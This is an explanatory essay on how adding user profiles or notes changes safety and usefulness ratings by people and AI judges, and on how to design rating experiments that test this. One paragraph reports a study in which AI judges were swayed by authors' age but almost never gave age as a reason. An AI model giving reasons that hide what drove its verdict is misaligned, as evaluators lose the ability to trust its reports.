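Giving an AI judge a user profile can change its safety rating of the same advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each response on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a person described in a profile. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles, which covered 14 facts such as income, debt and health.

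Without a user profile, o3 scored responses at about 5, or "safe". With the profile, it scored the same responses at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for low-risk users. The researchers then added up to five facts from the profile to the user's request and collected new responses. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores o3 gave without the profile.

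The drop makes sense, since advice can be riskier for someone with heavy debts or a chronic illness, but its size is less certain. The people who wrote the profiles had first described how unsafe advice could harm each client, and the judge had instructions to assess the response for that client. Nobody asked doctors or financial advisers to rate the same responses, so a two-point drop could be too large or too small.

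### Literal checking or reluctance to tie?

Malaviya and colleagues come closest to comparing people and AI judges on the same material, although people judged only a sample of the queries. Context alone changed which model won in all three pairs when AI judged, but in none when people did. Excluding ties, the share of wins for the first model in each pair moved by about 11, 5 and 12 percentage points among AI judges, and by about 5 at most among people.

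With context, AI judges' ties fell from 6–8% of queries to less than 1%, while human ties became more common in two of the three pairs. AI judges may check the listed conditions more literally, or they may tend to avoid ties.

But reluctance to call ties can't explain the changes in winner. A judge that only stopped calling ties would give extra wins to one or both models and take none away, yet Gemini's wins fell from 53% to 46% of queries, and Gemma's from 55% to 47%. Unless these drops came from changes in which queries had a majority verdict, the judges must have switched sides on some queries.

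AI judges don't avoid ties in general either. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models called ties on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs when they compared the relevance of passages. The format also affects how often they call ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave two responses identical scores about two-thirds of the time when it scored them separately, but almost always picked a winner when it compared them directly.

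Better evidence supports the idea that AI judges apply written criteria more literally than people do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges were stricter than human experts about whether research plans met each listed criterion, probably because the experts gave more credit for partly meeting one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives an example in which the top grade for factuality required an answer to be "entirely accurate". Human raters gave it to 50 of 120 answers, including some with errors, while an automatic judge gave it to 12 of 118. Literal reading can also make a judge more lenient than people, who marked self-contradictory replies as not "understandable" although the written criterion didn't ask them to.

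The instructions in *Contextualized Evaluations* also encouraged AI judges to count how many conditions each response met. A judge that did only this should have found many ties, since neither model had seen the conditions. Counting therefore probably explains much of the change in winners, and the judges' reluctance to declare ties helps explain why so few remained.

To separate literal checking from reluctance to call ties, researchers could give people and AI judges the same instructions and pairs of responses that meet equally many conditions. A literal checker should call a tie, while a judge that avoids ties would pick one response, and its choice might change with the order. Researchers could also test pairs in which one response meets the most important condition but fewer conditions overall. A judge that only counts conditions would reject that response. Finally, both groups could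 score each response separately, which removes the need to choose a winner. If context still changed the AI scores more than the human scores, reluctance to call ties couldn't be the reason.

### Can an AI judge try out a context design first?

Piloting a context design on AI judges can help find its faults, but you can't use it to predict how people will react. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, adding context changed the winner in all three pairs when AI judges chose, but in none of them when people did.

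Using AI judges to improve the instructions has a similar problem, because the points that confuse them may not be the ones that confuse people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, an AI model rewrote the parts of the scoring instructions on which five AI judges disagreed most. On all three data sets, the judges then agreed with people slightly less than when the model rewrote other parts, though the differences could be due to chance.

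A pilot is more informative when the question has a checkable answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on a verifiable criterion, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective ones. Usefulness to a particular user is usually subjective. In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (2025), AI labels of usefulness had low to moderate agreement with human labels, and did better in short search sessions.

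Evaluators also can't rely on a judge to explain what influenced it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving an author's age strongly affected some verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned age in their reasons. Comparing each judge's scores with and without the context is more reliable.

This comparison is cheap enough to run on every draft of a summary or profile. It can show that a summary reveals the verdict, or that a judge follows a note even when the conversation contradicts it. Evaluators can then fix these faults before paying human raters. They still need those raters to check whether people respond the same way, because a design that doesn't change an AI judge's scores could still mislead people.

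## How can the effect of added context be tested?

Researchers can test the effect of added context by showing the same responses to randomly assigned groups of raters, varying only the context between groups, and comparing each group's ratings with those of the users who made the requests. The film experiments did not include users' ratings.

### Start with users who can rate the responses

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 200 people who want a film to watch that evening. Each person talks to an AI assistant for several turns, sends a last message and then writes a short note about what they want. Two systems, A and B, each answer the last message without seeing the note. Each person then rates both responses for usefulness from 1 to 5. People write their notes before seeing the responses, so the responses can't influence the notes.

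The researchers reuse these 400 responses in every version of the test. If the systems wrote new responses for each version, the test would mix the effect of context on raters with its effect on the systems.

Every user should give a rating, since voluntary ratings, like those in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, tend to cluster at the extremes. In that study, ratings averaged 4.17 among people who completed a task and 3.05 among those who never started one, so asking users again after they have watched the film would also be worthwhile.

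### Six versions of the screen

Software assigns each rater at random to one of six versions of the task. All raters see the user's last message and one response, answer the same questions and earn the same hourly pay. The versions differ only in what appears beside the exchange.

| Added to the exchange | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | |
| Irrelevant text as long as the user's note | Nothing | Whether extra reading changes ratings, whatever the text is about |
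| Another user's note | Irrelevant text | Whether raters follow any statement of what someone wants |
| The user's own note | Another user's note | Whether it matters that the note is true of this user |
| The user's own note with one fact changed | The user's own note | Whether raters use that particular fact |
| The full conversation | The user's own note | Whether the note leaves out something raters need |

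Suppose raters score *The Notebook* lower when they see the user's note. They may have learned something about the user, or the extra reading may have made them more careful or more tired. If showing raters a paragraph about cinema ticket prices instead doesn't lower the score, researchers can rule out the amount of text as the cause.

Showing raters a different user's note tests whether any clear list of wishes would have the same effect as the user's own. The note should come from someone who made a similar request but wanted a different film, because raters would quickly dismiss one on an unrelated topic such as car repairs. If it raises agreement as much as the user's own note does, the higher agreement isn't evidence that raters understood the user better.

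To plant an error, researchers could change "made after 2000" to "made before 2000". Raters who use the date should then mark down *The Notebook*, which came out in 2004. If their scores don't change, they either skipped the date or gave it no weight. The error should concern different facts in different notes, because a wrong date is easier to check than a wrong mood.

Researchers need two more groups to test whether raters would follow a false note over better evidence. Both groups would see the full conversation, one with the true note and the other with the altered note.

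The most convincing sign that context helps would be ratings that move closer to the user's own with the true note but not with the irrelevant text. If the ratings also move away from the user's with the altered note, the raters were clearly using the facts in the note.

### Separate groups, or the same raters twice?

One way to test the effect of context is to have the same people rate each response with and without it, so that each rater's habitual strictness cancels out. This can make the estimate much more precise. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalysed a survey in which 453 people gave their views on government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", then answered again with the other wording. The estimated effect of the wording was 0.278 points on a three-point scale when both answers were used, with a standard error of 0.033. The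 first answers alone gave 0.289, with a standard error of 0.070. Matching the smaller error with one answer per person would take more than four times as many people.

The danger is carry-over, where the first version affects the second rating. Suppose half the raters start with context and half without. Averaging the two rounds then gives

measured effect = true effect + (carry-over after no context − carry-over after context) / 2

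Carry-over from the first rating to the second causes no error if it is the same in both orders, but added context makes that unlikely. A rater who has read that the user has already seen *The Notebook* can't forget it when the note is removed. A rater who starts without the note may instead stick too closely to their first score.

Suppose the note lowers scores by 1 point. Raters who start with it still remember it fully when they score without it, so their second score is also 1 point too low. Raters who start without it lower their score by only 0.6 when they see it, which leaves their second score 0.4 too high. The measured effect is −1 + (0.4 − (−1)) / 2 = −0.3, less than a third of the true effect.

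Testing for carry-over doesn't solve the problem, because the test is usually less likely to detect carry-over than the first round alone is to detect an effect of the same size. When Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers in the survey data, the test did not detect the change. They advise researchers to explain why carry-over should be equal in both orders, and to report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result.

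Survey researchers disagree about how much harm repeated questions do. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* found little or no bias across six studies. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* tested six classic experiments on 13,163 people and found that repeated questions consistently shrank the effects, though not by much on average. These were political science experiments, and someone answering a reworded question about welfare usually doesn't have to disregard a fact they learned earlier.

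Researchers could always show the version without context first, so that raters wouldn't have to forget context they had already seen. But some raters would stick to their first score, and others might change it only because someone asked again. A group that rates everything twice without added context would show how common such changes are.

Researchers can also give each rater some requests with notes and others without, but never the same response twice. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) uses this design in its simulations. This design prevents raters from carrying over facts about a particular user, but seeing how much a note can reveal may make them more cautious when there isn't one. Separate groups are therefore the safest choice for the main test. Researchers who collect ratings twice can still analyse the first round alone as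 a comparison between separate groups.

### When raters guess the aim

Raters who see a response again with a new note beside it can easily guess that the researchers expect a different score, and some may give one to be helpful. Researchers call this a demand effect. It is less likely when separate groups rate each version, because no rater sees the other versions. In their study of user replies, Siro and colleagues also presented the task to workers as an ordinary annotation job.

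Researchers can measure experimenter demand by deliberately hinting at the result they want. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this for 11 standard tasks and put the limits of the effect at 0.13 standard deviations on average. If usefulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, that is 0.13 points. Experimenter demand of that size could explain a very small effect of context but not a fall of a whole point.

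*Demand effects in survey experiments* tested more than 12,000 participants and found that they hardly adjusted their answers to fit the researchers' hypothesis. In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), Gaurav Sood suggests that many of them may not have known what the researchers wanted, because giving people information about the hypothesis usually did little to help them identify it. Raters who read everything carefully could be more likely to adjust their answers.

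Researchers can also ask raters at the end what they thought the study was about. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) recorded whether raters believed a clinician or an AI system had written each response, then compared the scores between the two guesses.

### Separating fit to the user from fit to the note

To detect context matching, researchers need some responses that fit only the user and others that fit only the note.

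In this invented example, the conversation shows that the user wants a love story made after 2000, but the note beside it says "a comedy made after 2000". Raters see both and judge how useful each film would be to the user. *Crazy, Stupid, Love* (2011) fits the user and the note. *Pride & Prejudice* (2005) fits only the user, *Paddington 2* (2017) fits only the note, and *Jaws* (1975) fits neither. Over many such requests, the mean ratings are:

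| | Fits the note | Doesn't fit the note |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the user | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Doesn't fit the user | 3.8 | 2.0 |

To find the effect of fitting the note, compare the two columns in each row and take the average:

effect of fitting the note = [(4.4 − 3.0) + (3.8 − 2.0)] / 2 = 1.6

effect of fitting the user = [(4.4 − 3.8) + (3.0 − 2.0)] / 2 = 0.8

Raters give fit to the note twice as much weight as fit to the user. They would also choose *Paddington 2* over *Pride & Prejudice*, by 3.8 to 3.0, even though the user asked for a love story. A rater who judged only usefulness to the user would give the false note no weight.

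*Paddington 2* might be a better-liked film. To control for this, researchers can include other users who want a comedy but whose notes falsely ask for a love story. The two films then swap places in the table, so their general appeal cancels out. The users' own ratings provide another check. Users never see the false notes, so their ratings should barely depend on whether a film fits the note.

Raters might also assume that the note is newer than the conversation and that the user has changed their mind, so the instructions should explain that the note describes the same conversation. Another group that sees the conversation without the note would show how strongly raters reward fit to the user when they have nothing to weigh against it.

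### A statistical model for the ratings

A simple comparison of averages ignores that each rater gives many scores and that several raters score the same response. A mixed model accounts for both:

score = b₀ + b₁ × context + b₂ × response + b₃ × (context × response) + rater + item + noise

In the main experiment, "context" is 1 if the rater sees the user's own note and 0 otherwise. "Response" is 1 for a response from system A and 0 for one from system B. Without the note, B's average is b₀ and A's lead over B is b₂. The note changes B's average by b₁ and A's lead by b₃, the interaction. The rater and item terms, known as random effects, allow some raters to be stricter than others and some requests to be easier to satisfy.

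Suppose A averages 3.8 and B averages 3.5 without the note, so b₀ is 3.5 and b₂ is 0.3. If the note lowers every score by half a point, b₁ is −0.5 and b₃ is 0. A falls to 3.3 and B to 3.0, so A still leads by 0.3. If b₃ is −0.6 instead, A falls to 2.7 and B still falls to 3.0, so B leads by 0.3.

If the only goal is to rank systems, the interaction therefore matters more than a uniform shift. A uniform shift still matters if a system has to reach a fixed pass mark, or if annotators saw context for only some of the responses.

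The interaction can be zero even when the note changes many verdicts, if it helps A on some requests and B on just as many others. Researchers can detect this by letting the note's effect vary between requests in the model, then checking how much it varies as well as its average. Howcroft and Rieser use similar model terms to allow for individual raters who favour one system. If each rater works only with the note or only without it, though, the model can't estimate how individual raters react to it.

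Leaving out the rater terms can produce false findings. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people did all the rating, standard tests found a false difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the expected 5%. Each rater judged every system, so a strict rater lowered all the systems' scores. If a separate group rates each version, a strict rater lowers the scores of only one version, so accounting for raters matters even more.

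Scores from 1 to 5 are also ordered grades, so the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model allows for this by estimating where each grade begins on an underlying scale. In simulations by Howcroft and Rieser, an ordinal model detected differences about as well with 50 items as an ordinary model did with 100.

The choice of model also affects how to interpret an interaction. In the film example, fitting the user adds 1.0 when the response misses the note but only 0.6 when it fits the note. That difference may just be due to the scale's upper limit, since a film that already scores 3.8 can't score much higher.

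Researchers test an interaction by fitting the model with and without b₃ and checking whether including it improves the fit more than chance would. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) used this method to test whether human experts and AI judges reacted differently to versions of an AI counsellor. Researchers could use the same test to check whether added context affects people and AI judges differently.

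### Where agreement comes from

Müller and colleagues measured reliability with a simpler model that divides the variation in scores into three parts. These are real differences between conversations (V_item), differences in strictness between raters (V_rater) and everything else (V_noise). The model is "crossed" because each rater judges several conversations and each conversation has several raters. For an average of k ratings,

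reliability = V_item / [V_item + (V_rater + V_noise) / k]

Averaging ratings from more raters shrinks the second part of the denominator, because strict and lenient raters balance out. For usefulness, a single rating has a reliability of 0.28, while the average of about five ratings has a reliability of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.72 / 5.14) = 0.67. Reaching 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" range begins, would take eight raters for usefulness and 22 for humanness, which has a single-rating reliability of only 0.12.

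In a context experiment, researchers should report all three parts for each version. Context can raise reliability by making raters equally strict, reducing noise or making the differences between responses clearer. It can also lower reliability while raising agreement. If a note leads every rater to give every response a 4, the raters agree perfectly, but V_item is zero and the ratings can't be used to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

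Müller and colleagues calculated in advance that 200 conversations with five raters each would give them an 80% chance of detecting a reliability as low as 0.06. For a true reliability of 0.6, they expected a 95% confidence interval about 0.12 wide, which is precise enough to detect only large changes between versions.

### How many ratings are enough?

Detecting the difference between GPT-4's two texts in *Context Does Matter*, where workers marked 60% and 52.5% of responses relevant, takes

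n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.525 × 0.475) / (0.60 − 0.525)² ≈ 680

independent judgements in each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called the power of the test. The film study compared 40 majority labels per version. If those labels were independent, its power to detect this difference was only about 10%.

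Real judgements aren't independent, because each rater makes several. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of ratings per person and r is the correlation between ratings by the same person. If r is 0.05 and everyone gives 20 ratings, the factor is 1.95 and each version needs about 1,330 judgements. With 10 ratings per person, each version needs about 990. Hiring more raters and giving each fewer responses is therefore better. Several ratings of one response also add less information than the same number of ratings spread across different responses.

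In the invented plan, five people rate each of the 400 responses in each version. Each version therefore needs 100 raters, who judge 20 responses each, for a total of 2,000 judgements. After the correction for shared raters, these judgements are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, which leaves some margin to account for five people rating the same response. All six versions together need 600 raters and 12,000 judgements. At $0.40 per judgement, the rate in the film studies, the raters would cost $4,800 before fees.

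An interaction, meaning that the added context affects judgements of one system more than the other, is harder to detect than the context's effect on a single system because it is a difference between two differences. If all the judgements are independent, detecting an interaction of 7.5 percentage points takes about twice as many judgements per group as detecting a single effect of that size. The interaction test also needs four groups (each system with and without the context) instead of two.

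Steen and Markert found that, for comparing average scores on a fixed budget, using more responses with one rater each always gave more statistical power than collecting repeated ratings. But agreement can't be measured with one rater per response, so if researchers also want to measure it, a sensible compromise is to collect five ratings for a subset of responses.

For more complicated designs, researchers can estimate power by simulation. They invent data with a known effect, run the planned analysis many times and count how often it finds the effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) did this for human ratings of text from two models. The simulation needed seven values:

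- the baseline score and the size of the effect
- how much raters differ in strictness, and in which model they prefer
- how much items differ in quality, and in which model does better on them
- the remaining noise

The most common design among the papers surveyed used three raters and 100 items. With typical values, that was too few to detect a difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

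### What to measure besides the average rating

The main outcome should be error against the user, which is the average size of the gap between the rater's score and the user's own. A change in the average rating doesn't show whether ratings improved, because raters can match the users' average exactly while scoring half the responses too high and the rest too low. Researchers should also report the average gap with its direction, too high or too low, because raters who always score half a point too low still put the responses in the right order.

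No version will bring the error to zero, because users' ratings are noisy too. If some users rate the same response twice, the difference between their two scores shows roughly how low the error could be.

To test whether context affects which system ranks highest, researchers can compare the system ranking from each context version with the ranking from the users' own scores. This works better with more than two systems. Rankings can be stable even when individual labels aren't, as in search tests. Steen and Markert found that agreement between people rating the coherence of summaries was only 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha. But when they split the data into halves with different raters and documents, the systems' scores correlated at 0.96. A difference in ranking between two context versions is meaningful only if it is larger than the usual difference between two such halves of the same version.

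The time annotators take is easy to record, but it can mislead if one version of the task has more questions than another, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

If all raters choose their reasons from the same list, those reasons can show whether they used the context. If raters write their reasons freely, the people who sort them shouldn't know which version each rater saw. Recording the length of each response also helps. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* added word count to its mixed model to check whether length was related to the scores.

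### Did the raters read the context?

If a note has no effect, raters may have ignored it, or they may have read it and decided it didn't matter. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) developed a way to see what raters read without eye-tracking equipment. Their screen blurs all the text except where the rater points the mouse, and it records every mouse movement. They had 300 people compare 1,000 pairs of AI responses, with three people judging each pair, and counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

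Raters read 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the responses. Some of the words they skipped were short ones like "the", which people hardly pause on anyway. But raters also skipped more words towards the end of a response, and they skipped more words in the response they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). They went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases.

These raters weren't given a note with extra context, so we don't know how they would have read one. Researchers could use a similar screen to see whether raters open a note, how much of it they read, and whether they go back to it after reading the response. If raters also skip the ends of notes, they would miss an error planted there, so researchers should vary where they plant it.

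Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words (58%) as those who disagreed (57%). Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed.

Mouse tracking may also change how people read. Some participants complained that it slowed them down, and blurring a note might make raters curious about it. It would be safer to use mouse tracking with a separate group than in the main experiment.

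On an ordinary screen, researchers can ask raters a question about the note. They should ask it after the rating so that it doesn't tell raters what to look for. They shouldn't remove raters who get it wrong, because that would compare only the careful readers in the groups with notes to everyone in the group without. It is fairer to exclude people based on a question that every group can answer, such as one about the response.

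### Write down the plan first

Six versions make 15 pairs, and testing each pair on six outcomes gives 90 comparisons. If context had no effect, four or five of them would look significant at the 5% level. Researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data could base a paper on those false positives.

Researchers can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means filing a time-stamped plan before they collect any data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of research on language technology. On the standard form it reprints, researchers state the hypothesis, conditions, measures, exclusion rules, sample size and exact analysis. For the film experiment, the plan might name one main comparison, such as how far annotators' ratings are from users' ratings when annotators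 see the user's own note, compared with when they see irrelevant text of the same length. Any other analysis would count as exploratory.

The most common objection to preregistration is that researchers often get their best ideas from looking at the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept this and suggest exploring first, then testing the idea on new data with a preregistered plan. Researchers can also depart from a plan if they report the change. Preregistration can't stop someone from filing a plan for a study they have already run, and it doesn't improve a poor design.

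Preregistration makes failed predictions harder to hide. Schroeder and colleagues preregistered a prediction that a model's suggestions would make annotators faster, and they reported that it was wrong.
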